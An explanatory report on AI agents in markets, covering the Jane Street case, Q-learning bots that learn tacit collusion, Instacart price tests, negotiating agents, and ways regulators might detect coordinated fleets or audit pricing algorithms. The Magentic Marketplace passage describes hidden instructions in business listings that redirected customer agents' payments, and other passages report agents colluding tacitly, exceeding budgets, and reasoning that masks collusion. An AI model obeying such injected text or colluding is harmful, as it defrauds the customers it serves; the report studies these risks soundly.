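More than a year later, the two sides were still arguing about documents. Jane Street wants SEBI's order logs, including the times, prices and counterparties of trades. SEBI says it has already handed over everything it relied on, and that counterparties are irrelevant because it doesn't accuse the firm of colluding with them. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal heard final arguments on 21 October 2026 and postponed its decision. That decision concerns only the documents, and SEBI says it is still investigating.

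The logs could matter to the defence. Jane Street knows what it traded, but how far it moved the index also depends on what everyone else was doing at the time.

Indian retail traders have lost far more than SEBI accuses Jane Street of taking. SEBI reported in July 2025 that individuals lost a net 1.06 trillion rupees or so on equity derivatives (options and futures on shares and indices) in the year to March 2025, and that 91% of them lost money. Jane Street's allegedly unlawful gains over more than two years equal less than 5% of that one-year loss, and some of those gains probably came from professional traders.

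Much smaller firms can try the same thing. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026, SEBI accused two related Indian companies of using alternating futures trades to distort the prices of less heavily traded stocks and of profiting on options.

### Bots that learn to hold back

Trading bots with separate owners can also learn to act partly as if one firm controlled them. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two bots know what an asset is really worth. A market maker sets the price based on the total of all orders, without knowing who sent them. Some of the other traders buy and sell at random, and others respond only to the price, as retail traders who follow charts often do.

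Suppose a share usually trades at £100, and both bots have information showing that it is now worth £112. They can profit by buying, but every thousand shares they buy raises the price by £1.

| | Shares each bot buys | Price | Each bot's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each maximises its own profit | 4,000 | £108 | £16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | £106 | £18,000 |
| Only one holds back | 3,000 and 4,500 | £107.50 | £13,500 and £20,250 |

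Both bots earn more if both limit their buying, but each could then earn even more by buying more. In the simulation, each bot had its own Q-learning program, like the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, and pursued only its own profit. In a market with little random trading, they still reached a profit gain of about 0.75, where 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. A perfect cartel would earn only 12.5% more than two competing bots, and the simulated bots earned about 10% more.

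When there was little random trading, the bots could tell from the previous price whether both had held back. If the price had moved too far towards the asset's true value, both traded aggressively for the next period or two and then returned to holding back. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected random order that moved the price against the bots. An order about 0.25% of the size of a bot's usual order had no effect on their behaviour. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both bots trade more aggressively, by similar amounts. When the researchers hid the previous price from the bots, the extra profit disappeared.

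When there is a lot of random trading, the bots can't tell enough from the price to punish each other, but they still hold back because of how they learn. A bot that buys heavily on an unlucky day makes a large loss and stops buying heavily. If it gets lucky, it overrates heavy buying, keeps doing it, and discovers its mistake. So only the mistakes that make heavy trading look worse than it is tend to last. When Dou and colleagues forced one bot to trade more heavily for a period, it made extra profit and the other bot didn't react. They call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the one based on punishment "artificial intelligence".

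In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement and the bots have none. This matters legally but doesn't change what other traders lose.

Prices become less informative when bots hold back. In the example, competing bots move the price two thirds of the way from £100 to £112, but bots that hold back move it only halfway. Prices were also less accurate in the simulations, and the market was less liquid, meaning each order moved the price more.

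The other traders lose much more to the bots' better information than to the bots' collusion. In the market with little random trading, each bot earned about 54 in the model's units, almost all of it from the investors who respond only to the price. Those investors lost about 108 in total, but would have lost roughly 98 if the bots had competed.

The simulated bots needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. A real firm would have to do most of this training in a simulated market without its rivals' actual bots, so its bots and theirs might not learn to hold back together in the real market.

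A firm that owned both bots could tell each to buy 3,000 shares, but this works only if nobody else knows what the share is worth. If three independent bots know, each buys 3,000 shares and earns £9,000. If one firm then takes over two of them and maximises their joint profit, those two buy 4,000 shares between them, and the third bot also buys 4,000. The firm's two bots earn £16,000 together instead of £18,000, while the third bot's profit rises to £16,000. The third bot buys some of the shares that the firm gives up, much as human drivers refill a road that a fleet has cleared.

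### Bots and people in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a particular event happens. By April 2026, monthly trading on the two largest, Polymarket and Kalshi, had reached nearly $24 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026).

General-purpose AI models have lost money on prediction markets. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a group of models traded with real money for a month from 9 February 2026. They lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could choose from all markets. Before fees, the traders on the other side gained what the models lost. However, a month is a short test, and models have improved a lot since then. A trading firm would also probably use specialised bots instead of general-purpose models.

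Most people do badly against the market as a whole. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders and waited, as market makers do, while unsuccessful ones accepted prices that others had posted. Of 2 million accounts active since early 2025, more than 100,000 lost at least $1,000, though almost half made or lost less than $10, according to a Bloomberg analysis described in PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*.

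These figures don't separate bots from people. Bots may well make much of the profit, since posting and updating thousands of limit orders is easier for a program, but skilled people could too. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) also notes that one person may use several accounts on Polymarket, so the profits could be even more concentrated than they look.

Prediction markets also give traders a new way to profit by taking a loss in another market. Some Polymarket contracts pay out based on whether a cryptocurrency's price rises or falls over as little as five minutes. A trader who has bet heavily on "up" could buy the currency just before the deadline to raise its price, accepting a loss on the purchase to win the larger bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds signs of manipulation mainly in bitcoin, which attracts most of the betting. By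 March 2026, soon after the five-minute version launched, traders were putting roughly $30 million a day into these bitcoin contracts.

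## What changes when one company's AI agents deal with millions of separate customers?

When all of a company's AI agents follow one policy, the company can use every conversation to learn which offer earns it the most, while each customer sees only their own offer. This hurts customers if the company had been more generous than it needed to be, and helps them if it had been charging more than the most profitable price. In a well-documented recent case, the totals grocery shoppers saw for the same basket differed by about 7%, apparently at random. Customers can use their own AI agents to bargain, but the agents tested so far have had weaknesses that sellers could exploit.

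### A call centre with one policy

Suppose a phone company has 500 employees handling calls from customers who want to cancel. One employee in four gives the largest discount to anyone who complains enough, and the others rarely do. A customer who dislikes the first answer can hang up and call again, and four calls give a 68% chance of reaching at least one generous employee.

If a company's AI agents all follow one policy, a customer who is refused gains nothing by calling again. The agents have a record of the first call, apply the same rule, and don't get tired or embarrassed. Unlike some human employees, they also won't make an exception for a good reason, such as a death in the family, unless the company has allowed for it.

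Having one policy can also hurt the company, because people can exploit a policy once they can predict it, as they can with robotaxis that always brake. If a customer finds a phrase that gets a bigger discount and posts it online, other customers can use it until the company changes the policy. A customer who persuades one human employee doesn't change how the other 499 respond.

Many human call centres already use scripts and keep records, so some of these changes are only of degree. Companies also use AI agents to deal with many suppliers. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses Pactum's AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

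### Three offers to 30,000 callers

Suppose a subscription costs $25 a month, and 30,000 customers call to cancel. The company's agents offer each of them a randomly chosen price of $20, $15 or $10 a month for six months. Keeping a customer costs the company almost nothing.

| Offer per month | Callers who stay, out of 10,000 | Company's revenue over six months | Callers' gain or loss compared with $15 |
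| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 3,000 | $360,000 | −$120,000 |
| $15 | 5,000 | $450,000 | – |
| $10 | 7,000 | $420,000 | +$180,000 |

(The last column includes people who leave at the higher price. For example, 2,000 callers would stay for $15 but not for $20. If the most they would pay is spread evenly between the two, losing the $15 offer costs them an average of $15 each over six months.)

The company adopts the $15 offer. The 3,000 customers who accepted $20 pay $60 more over six months than they would have with the best offer, and another 4,000 turned down $20 but would have stayed for $10. None of these customers can tell this from their own call.

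Whether later callers gain depends on what the company offered before the test. If its employees used to offer $20, every 10,000 callers are now $120,000 better off in total, and the company earns $90,000 more. If they used to offer $10, the same number of callers are $180,000 worse off, and the company earns only $30,000 more.

The $15 offer brings in $45 per caller and the $10 offer brings in $42. An employee who takes 20 such calls a day would need about a working year to detect that difference reliably, so a call centre where each employee learned only from their own calls might never have raised the price.

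Callers may also save time, because AI agents can answer many calls at once. Skipping a 20-minute queue is worth $5 to someone who values an hour at $15. That caller is better off if the offer stays the same, but not if they pay $30 more over six months.

The company can test wordings in the same way. At $15 a month, a wording that persuades two more callers in a hundred to stay brings in an extra $1.8 million per million callers. The revenue figures look the same whether the wording reminds people of a feature they had forgotten or makes cancelling sound riskier than it is.

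The company could next predict which price each caller will accept. With perfect predictions, 3,000 of every 10,000 callers would pay $20, 2,000 would pay $15 and 2,000 would pay $10, for a total of $660,000. Compared with charging everyone $15, the first group would lose $90,000 and the last group would gain $30,000. So personalised prices can help the customers least willing to pay while making customers as a whole worse off.

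With different numbers, customers as a whole could gain. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows how to calculate the largest gain and the largest loss to customers consistent with observed market data. An authority could use this method to examine a company's pricing after the fact.

### Price tests on real shoppers

Online price tests are at least 25 years old. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) cites a September 2000 statement from Amazon about its random price testing. The best recent evidence concerns Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3%, and that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment.

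*Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five tests that the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. Volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from the same store into their Instacart carts at the same time. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent in usable data.

About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and for those products the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs from one Washington store had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The gap for whole baskets averaged about 7%.

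The researchers found no significant link between prices and shoppers' age, income, race, gender or past use of Instacart. This fits the company's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, though a sample of 193 could be too small to detect a weak one.

According to the report, such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is the gap between always getting the highest prices and always getting the lowest. If the software reassigned families at random from test to test, most of that gap would cancel out over a year. As with the cancellation offers, the lasting effect depends on which prices the retailers adopted afterwards, and the study didn't measure that.

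It is also unclear which price was standard. Instacart said most customers saw the standard price. At a Seattle store, 62% of the volunteers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, so if that was the standard price, the others were getting a discount. For one bottle of ketchup, the selling price was $4.99 for everyone, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

Instacart announced the end of the tests on 22 December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). In its statement, Instacart denied ever basing the tests on personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and promotions continue. The company had told Groundwork Collaborative that brands advertising on the platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour when deciding on discounts. Two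 families who see the same price may therefore still pay different amounts.

A retailer can run price tests without treating customers differently. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes an online retailer that varied its discounts by product instead of by customer to avoid price discrimination.

There is less evidence about prices that depend on personal data. According to TechSpot, an earlier study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that companies could use such data to charge more to people who seem new to a market, such as new parents and first-time car buyers. That finding doesn't show how often they do this. If rivals personalise prices with the same program, customers are less likely to escape a bad price by going elsewhere.

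In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Delta and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. The inquiry also covers how some of them calculate gig workers' pay, and it is not a finding of wrongdoing (James, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, 2026). Two months earlier, the agency had said it would act against undisclosed personalised pricing (FoodNavigator, *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing*, 2026).

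### Learning to hold out

A company can also train its agents to haggle. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, simulated a seller with one product and three possible buyers, all of them language models. Each buyer had a secret budget and could see only its own chat with the seller. The seller had seven messages to divide among the three buyers.

Liu and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the product's cost and its list price the seller kept in the sales it completed:

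| Seller | Share of the gap kept | Attempts that ended in a sale | Sales that went to the buyer with the highest budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 5% | 36% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning | 18% | 68% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 70% | 83% | 99.5% |

The general-purpose models gave in easily. In one case, the untrained Qwen model had an item that cost $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. It sold to the first buyer for $19.00 without contacting the other two. After training, it asked all three buyers for the full list price. One raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted.

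The training rewarded the model for profit and penalised it for selling below cost. It first learned to avoid such losses, then to complete more sales at low prices, and only then to find the buyer with the most money and hold out. So customers may be able to wear down an agent that runs on an ordinary language model, but the company can train that weakness away, and one with millions of past conversations has plenty of material for doing so.

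However, holding out can also drive customers away. In a second test, with five more varied buyers, the trained seller kept 77% of the gap but completed only 71% of its attempted sales, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. The simulated seller had only one item, so it needed only one buyer, whereas a subscription company loses revenue from every customer who leaves.

People may not bargain the way simulated buyers do. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026), 1,395 people in the UK took part in auctions against another person or an AI agent. They escalated against a rival labelled human and held back against one labelled an optimising machine.

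Holding back in an auction can keep people from overpaying. In a refund dispute, it could lead them to give up too soon, though the experiment didn't test this. If it does, a company would gain by telling customers how good its agent is. The "Self-driving" label in the Dutch field test had the opposite effect, presumably because it made drivers expect a careful car rather than one that is hard to beat.

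### Agents on the customer's side

Customers could use their own agents, which can contact many sellers, remember every offer and negotiate for as long as it takes. These agents may still be weaker than the company's. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models in negotiations over real products, from electronics to homes. Both sides were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost.

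When the same strong model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides, buyers got about 6% off the retail price. Buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2% more than that against the same seller. When the seller had the weaker model, it took in 7 to 14% less. (Its profit would fall by a larger percentage, since its costs stay the same.)

The seller's model affected discounts more than the buyer's did. Average discounts varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when the buyer was the weakest, but by 2.6 points across buyer models when the seller was the weakest. This suggests that a company has more to gain from a better agent than a customer does, though both comparisons involve only the weakest opponent.

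Some buyer agents made mistakes a careful person wouldn't. The model that overspent most often exceeded its user's budget in 12% of negotiations. Agents with generous budgets also settled sooner, and average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between budgets. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent with a small budget can only afford to buy at a large discount. But some agents revealed a high budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price.

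People may not notice that their agent is doing badly. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees in four parallel markets, only one of which counted for real. In two markets, a random half of the participants had a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was just $12. Participants still rated the two models' deals as almost identical in fairness. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

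The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues. But their ratings suggest a limit to the satisfaction surveys that many companies use to judge customer service. A survey may show that customers like a service agent without showing whether they got the same refund or discount as others. Checking that requires comparing the terms each customer received.

### When a few firms supply the customers' agents

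Suppose 3,000 of the 30,000 callers use agents from one provider, and these agents share the offers they get from the company. After a few calls they all know about the $10 offer and can refuse to pay more. If the company gives in, it earns $3 less per caller than with its $15 offer, while the callers gain $18 each on average. The provider now operates its own fleet, and its commitment benefits the customers. They would gain much less if their agents didn't share information.

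This depends on the provider wanting low prices. A provider that also earns commissions from sellers or supplies the company's agents may prefer deals that keep both sides paying it.

Giving everyone the same kind of agent doesn't guarantee balance either. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which households trade electricity. When language models did all the bidding, prices kept rising and sellers took a growing share of the gains from trade. The buyers' agents accepted smaller and smaller gains because a failed trade would have left them with nothing.

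A widely used agent is also a more attractive target for manipulation. A seller might spend $100,000 to find a trick that makes an agent overpay by $1 per purchase. The trick would bring in only $10,000 from an agent with a thousand users who each buy ten things, but $1 million from an agent that makes a million purchases.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft looked for such weaknesses in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents deal with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Some models came close to the best possible result for customers when a perfect search gave them the three best matches. With ordinary search, longer lists of results led to worse choices. Customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of results rose from three to a hundred.

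All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues point out that businesses would then gain more from replying fast than from improving what they sell. A chain whose agents reply within a second could win business from a café owner who checks messages between customers, even if the café charges less. A provider might prevent this by making its agents wait for several offers.

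The researchers also let businesses fill their descriptions with invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors and hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may resist better, but customers with cheap or outdated agents would remain vulnerable.

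Sellers don't have to plan such exploitation. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents. For example, a platform might learn to show its most profitable products where agents tend to pick them, while sellers learn which descriptions agents favour and raise their prices.

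## Can an outsider detect that many agents share one controller?

Behaviour alone rarely proves that many agents share one controller. A city that already knows a fleet's size and goal can calculate how many fleet cars are on each road, and a regulator can test whether prices are too high for sellers acting separately. But separately owned agents can produce the same patterns. Records that tie each agent to its owner are more direct evidence, if they are accurate.

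### Finding a fleet in traffic counts

Suppose a city counts the cars on each of two roads but can't tell fleet cars from the rest. Jamróz and Kucharski prove in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* that the city can work out how many fleet cars are on each road, provided the operator gives its own cars' travel time more weight than other drivers'.

The method runs the operator's calculation backwards. A selfish operator spreads its cars so that the marginal delay, *t* + *f* · *t*′, is the same on every road it uses. If *m* is that shared value, the number of fleet cars on a used road is

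*f* = (*m* − *t*) / *t*′

where *t* is the travel time on the road and *t*′ is the delay that one more car adds to each journey there. The city can calculate both from its counts. It doesn't know *m*, but the fleet cars on all the roads have to add up to the fleet's known size, and only one value of *m* makes them do so.

In the simulated traffic with a selfish fleet of 100, the city would count 683 cars on A and 317 on B:

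| | Road A | Road B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars counted | 683 | 317 |
| Travel time, *t* | 14.33 min | 17.36 min |
| Delay per extra car, *t*′ | 0.0273 min | 0.0149 min |
| Fleet cars if the fleet used both roads (*m* = 17.25) | 107 | −7 |
| Fleet cars after ruling out negative numbers | 100 | 0 |

The number is negative, so the operator sends no cars to B, and all 100 are on A. The marginal delay on A is 17.06 minutes. A fleet car that moved to B would need 17.36 minutes, so the operator has no reason to move one.

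Small counting errors change the estimate only slightly. If a selfish fleet has 276 cars and the city counts 670 cars on A and 330 on B, the formula estimates that about 186 fleet cars are on A. If the city miscounts 680 and 320 instead, the estimate falls by 13.

However, the counts would also be 670 and 330 with no fleet, so the city can't tell from them whether a fleet exists and has to know its size already. If the city mistook the fleet of 100 cars for one of 200, it would place 142 of them on A and 58 on B, and nothing in the counts would look wrong.

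The city also has to know the operator's objective. Suppose the fleet of 100 is social and sends all its cars via B. After the human drivers adjust, the city counts about 645 cars on A and 355 on B. If the city assumes the fleet is selfish, the formula puts all 100 fleet cars on A, when they are actually all on B.

Even a city that knows the fleet is social may be unable to find it. A social operator counts the delay to everybody, so it compares roads by *t* + *F* · *t*′, where *F* is the total number of cars on the road. The number of fleet cars, *f*, has dropped out of the calculation. With 500 cars, such an operator can produce the system optimum from many different starting points:

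| Humans on A and B | Fleet cars on A and B | Cars the city counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 and 100 | 197 and 303 | 597 and 403 |
| 300 and 200 | 297 and 203 | 597 and 403 |

An altruistic fleet can be just as hard to find. If three roads carry 30, 30 and 40 cars, and 30 of the cars belong to an altruistic fleet, the whole fleet could be on the first road or the second, keeping out of the humans' way in both cases. Jamróz and Kucharski point out that a city has less need to detect such fleets.

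The theorem assumes that the operator predicts the day's human traffic correctly and then does what is best for that day. An operator that commits to its routes in advance, or chooses them at random each morning, doesn't follow the formula. If drivers have different destinations, the city also needs to know how many fleet cars make each kind of trip. The formula gives the number of fleet cars on each road but doesn't identify them. The paper doesn't test the method on real traffic. Even if it works there, it is better suited to monitoring a fleet registered with the city than to discovering a hidden one.

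### Do prices rise as more firms subscribe?

For prices, the question is often whether competitors agreed to use the same vendor's software. The conduct test on American rents is whether prices fit those that would maximise the firms' combined profit. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, proposes the simpler check of whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms subscribe.

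If firms decide separately whether to subscribe, the fee-maximising vendor in Harrington's other models keeps the average price at the competitive level, however many firms subscribe. If a group of firms agrees that all or none of them will subscribe, no member can stay out and undercut the others. The vendor can then maximise the group's joint profit, and a larger group faces fewer outside competitors.

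The next table applies the paper's formulas to a city with many landlords like the two in the earlier example, where the competitive rent is $1,000.

| Share of landlords who subscribe | Everyone's average rent, separate decisions | Subscribers' average rent, with an agreement | Other landlords' rent, with an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $1,000 | $1,021 | $1,001 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,045 | $1,002 |
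| 75% | $1,000 | $1,071 | $1,005 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,100 | – |

Harrington also considers looking at the other landlords' rents, but in this example they rise by only $5, and in practice those landlords might be slow to react. Comparing subscribers with non-subscribers is also less reliable, because if landlords with low costs are more likely to subscribe, their lower costs can hide the effect of an agreement.

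The test needs a list of subscribers, their prices, and data on anything else that affects prices. The share of subscribers also has to vary, either between cities or over time. A competition authority can usually get the subscriber list from the vendor through legal proceedings.

Several things can distort the result. The software makes rents follow demand more closely as more landlords subscribe, so a sample drawn only from areas with strong demand would show rents rising with the share of subscribers even without an agreement. If landlords with high costs subscribe first, the average rent can fall as others join, which would hide an agreement. If those with low costs subscribe first, the average can rise without one. The test also fails if every landlord, including those who don't use the software, is part of the agreement, because rents are then at the monopoly level whatever the share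 of subscribers.

A vendor that knew about the test could pass it by keeping its average price flat. Harrington expects the test to keep some of its power, because keeping the average price flat would cost the vendor money.

A positive result does not prove an agreement. A vendor might misjudge demand because it tests higher rents in all its clients' buildings at once. This error grows with the number of clients, so the vendor would set exactly the rents in the "with an agreement" column even without an agreement. Harrington describes the test as circumstantial evidence, to use alongside other evidence such as messages between the firms.

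Harrington reports that the study of German petrol stations found the predicted pattern: stations that had adopted the software charged more where more of the other stations had adopted it too. This shows that the test can work with public data, but it is weak evidence that the stations had an agreement, because the researchers didn't know who supplied the software. Much of their evidence also comes from markets with two or three stations, whereas his model assumes many sellers, and he says the test can't be applied to only two. The American rents described earlier also fit the pattern.

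With access to the pricing program, a regulator can run a version of the test that needs no market data. It enters a range of made-up demand conditions and compares the recommended prices at different subscription rates. With the same landlords, the program would recommend:

| | Half of landlords subscribe | All landlords subscribe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate decisions, strong area | $1,200 | $1,225 |
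| Separate decisions, weak area | $800 | $775 |
| Agreement, strong area | $1,245 | $1,325 |
| Agreement, weak area | $845 | $875 |

If landlords decided separately, an increase in the share who subscribe to the pricing program raises rents in strong areas and lowers them in weak ones, whereas with an agreement it raises rents almost everywhere. This test works only if the program takes that share as an input, or if the vendor has kept old versions from when it had fewer clients.

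### Auditing one seller at a time

A regulator may not know which sellers use the same software, or the sellers' programs may have learned to charge high prices on their own. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing each seller's own price record. The audit estimates how much more the seller could have earned, on average per period, by replacing each price it charged with a better one while other sellers' prices stayed the same. This amount is the seller's *calibrated regret*.

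Suppose the two landlords both charge $1,100 every month. Either could have earned $810 more a month by charging $1,010, so each has a regret of $810. If both charge $1,000, neither could earn more by changing only its own price, so their regret is zero.

The calculation holds the other landlord's rent fixed, so a landlord can't justify charging $1,100 by saying that a cut would have started a price war. The landlord also can't justify it by saying that the program never tried a lower rent. The audit therefore doesn't have to settle whether punishment or incomplete learning keeps prices high. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that this standard identifies both tit-for-tat strategies and programs that make statistical mistakes.

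Hartline and colleagues show why it isn't enough to compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. In their example, two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents, and their customers value each product at anything up to €1. Competition would lead to prices of about 50 and 55 cents. Suppose one seller can recognise customers who would pay at most 50 cents for either product. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it passes this weaker test. But whenever it charged 66 cents, it would have earned more by charging 60, so it has positive calibrated regret.

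Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, find that the weaker standard can fail even when neither seller has special information. One seller can manipulate many common learning algorithms into charging high prices a substantial part of the time, and both sellers still pass. Under the stricter standard, the manipulated seller might pass but the manipulator would fail, so the regulator has to audit every seller.

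### How the auditor reads a price record

The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. To make this possible, the pricing program chooses at random among several prices and records the odds, the price chosen and the resulting sales. Suppose a landlord's program charges $1,010 in one month out of ten and rents out 81 apartments each time. The auditor counts each of those months as 810 apartments and every other month as zero, so the average is 81, the correct figure.

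The 2024 audit works only for programs that sometimes try every allowed price. The 2025 version drops this requirement but makes the least favourable assumption about any untried price. It assumes that the seller would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it tried or, if it never tried a lower one, that every customer would have bought. A seller that always charges the same competitive price can therefore fail, because its record contains no evidence that a lower price would have been less profitable.

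The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs either, and uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. A seller with high prices can therefore pass. The landlord who charges $1,100 has a regret of $810 if a rented apartment costs them $200 a month, but none if it costs them $380.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem when they simulated a million rounds in which the two sellers from the earlier example used Q-learning programs. Prices mostly settled at 60 and 65 cents, above the competitive prices of 50 and 55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents per round at its true cost of 10 cents, but it fell to about 0.3 cents if the auditor allowed for costs of up to 30 cents. An auditor who set the regret limit at 0.6 cents would catch this seller only if they knew its costs fairly well.

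The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. Both papers give a number of pricing decisions that is enough for a reliable audit:

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/*α*) · (*kp*/*r*)² · (1/*π* + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of possible prices, *p* is the highest possible price, *r* is the regret the regulator tolerates, *α* is the accepted chance of error, and *π* is the lowest probability with which the program charges any price it uses. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most *r* passes with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. A seller whose regret is at least 2*r*, even at the plausible cost that makes its regret lowest, fails with a probability of at least 1 − *α*.

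Suppose there are ten possible prices up to €1, the regulator tolerates a regret of 1 cent and a 5% chance of error, and the program charges each price at least 1% of the time. By the formula, the audit then needs about 170 billion pricing decisions, which would take more than 5,000 years at one per second. This is the worst case, and a rough estimate needs far less data. But the audit adds an error margin based on the same calculation, so if the program charges its rarest price exactly 1% of the time, even a seller with no regret would need at least a quarter of that many decisions to pass. The million-round simulation left out this margin when comparing its estimates with the limit. With the margin, every seller would have failed. Hartline and colleagues suggest the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions, and finding a version that needs less data is still an open problem.

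A failed audit shows that a seller passed up profit, but not why. One operator may be maximising the total profit of several sellers, independent programs may have learned not to undercut each other, or the seller may just have a bad program. Passing an audit doesn't rule out coordination. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that some coordination leaves no trace in any single agent's prices, so a regulator also has to compare agents with one another. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that reading a pricing agent's written reasoning isn't enough by itself either.

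### Similar behaviour and similar timing

Comparing agents can reveal that a market has fewer independent participants than it seems to. Suppose ten accounts each handle a tenth of all sales. If all ten are independent, the standard measure of concentration, which was 61 for Seattle's landlords, is 1,000. If one operator controls four of them, it is 2,200.

Xu and colleagues found a larger difference in real auctions for the right to assemble the next batch of transactions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 operators. Counting operators instead of identities made measured concentration about three and a half times as high, and also grouping bidders that behaved alike made it more than four times as high.

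However, similar behaviour doesn't reliably show who controls an account. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids from 24 days and measured how closely pairs of bidders moved together, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Honest bidders often moved together so closely that, to keep false alarms to 5%, a test had to ignore every pair scoring below a threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81. More data didn't lower the threshold, because the similarity wasn't due to chance.

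A 5% false alarm rate is also high when there are many accounts. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so even if all the accounts were unrelated, the test would flag about 25,000 pairs. An investigator could use such a list to decide where to look first, but not to accuse anyone.

The same problem affects timing. If two accounts are each active in 5% of all minutes, they would both be active in about 25 of every 10,000 minutes by chance. If they are both active in 400, something connects them, but it could be one operator or a news feed that both owners follow.

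Agents can also behave alike because they run on the same model. Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated auctions with 20 language models from 19 developers, each given three different instructions. After removing the effect of information that all bidders could see, they found an average correlation of 0.053 between two agents with the same model and almost exactly zero between agents with different models. That is far too weak to trigger the test on the Ethereum bids, but an outsider using a more sensitive test could mistake a shared model for a shared owner.

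Sudden, simultaneous changes may be more informative than everyday similarity. When about 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the same evening, anyone could see that they depended on the same system. If a hundred supposedly independent shops change their pricing rules in the same minute, they probably share an operator, a vendor or a model provider. An investigator would still have to find out which, for example by checking whether the vendor's other customers changed their rules at the same time.

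### Records that name the operator

Financial regulators can often look up who is behind an order instead of having to infer it. Researchers could tell from the London Stock Exchange's message records which firms won the races to trade at outdated prices, and SEBI could combine the trades of Jane Street's linked entities. Jane Street's defence concerns the purpose of those trades, not who made them.

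Such records are only as reliable as the link between each account and its real owner. A firm can trade through a subsidiary or a partner, and on Polymarket one person may use several accounts. Payment details, shared addresses and company registers can expose some of these connections, but an outsider usually can't see them.

A register of AI agents could extend the same approach to online shopping and customer service. Each operator would register and receive a secret digital key, which its agents would use to sign their messages. A shop, customer or regulator could then check the signature against the register. A valid signature would prove that the agent had access to a registered operator's key, but not that the operator is independent of the others on the register, because one company could register its agents under several names or lend its key to somebody else.

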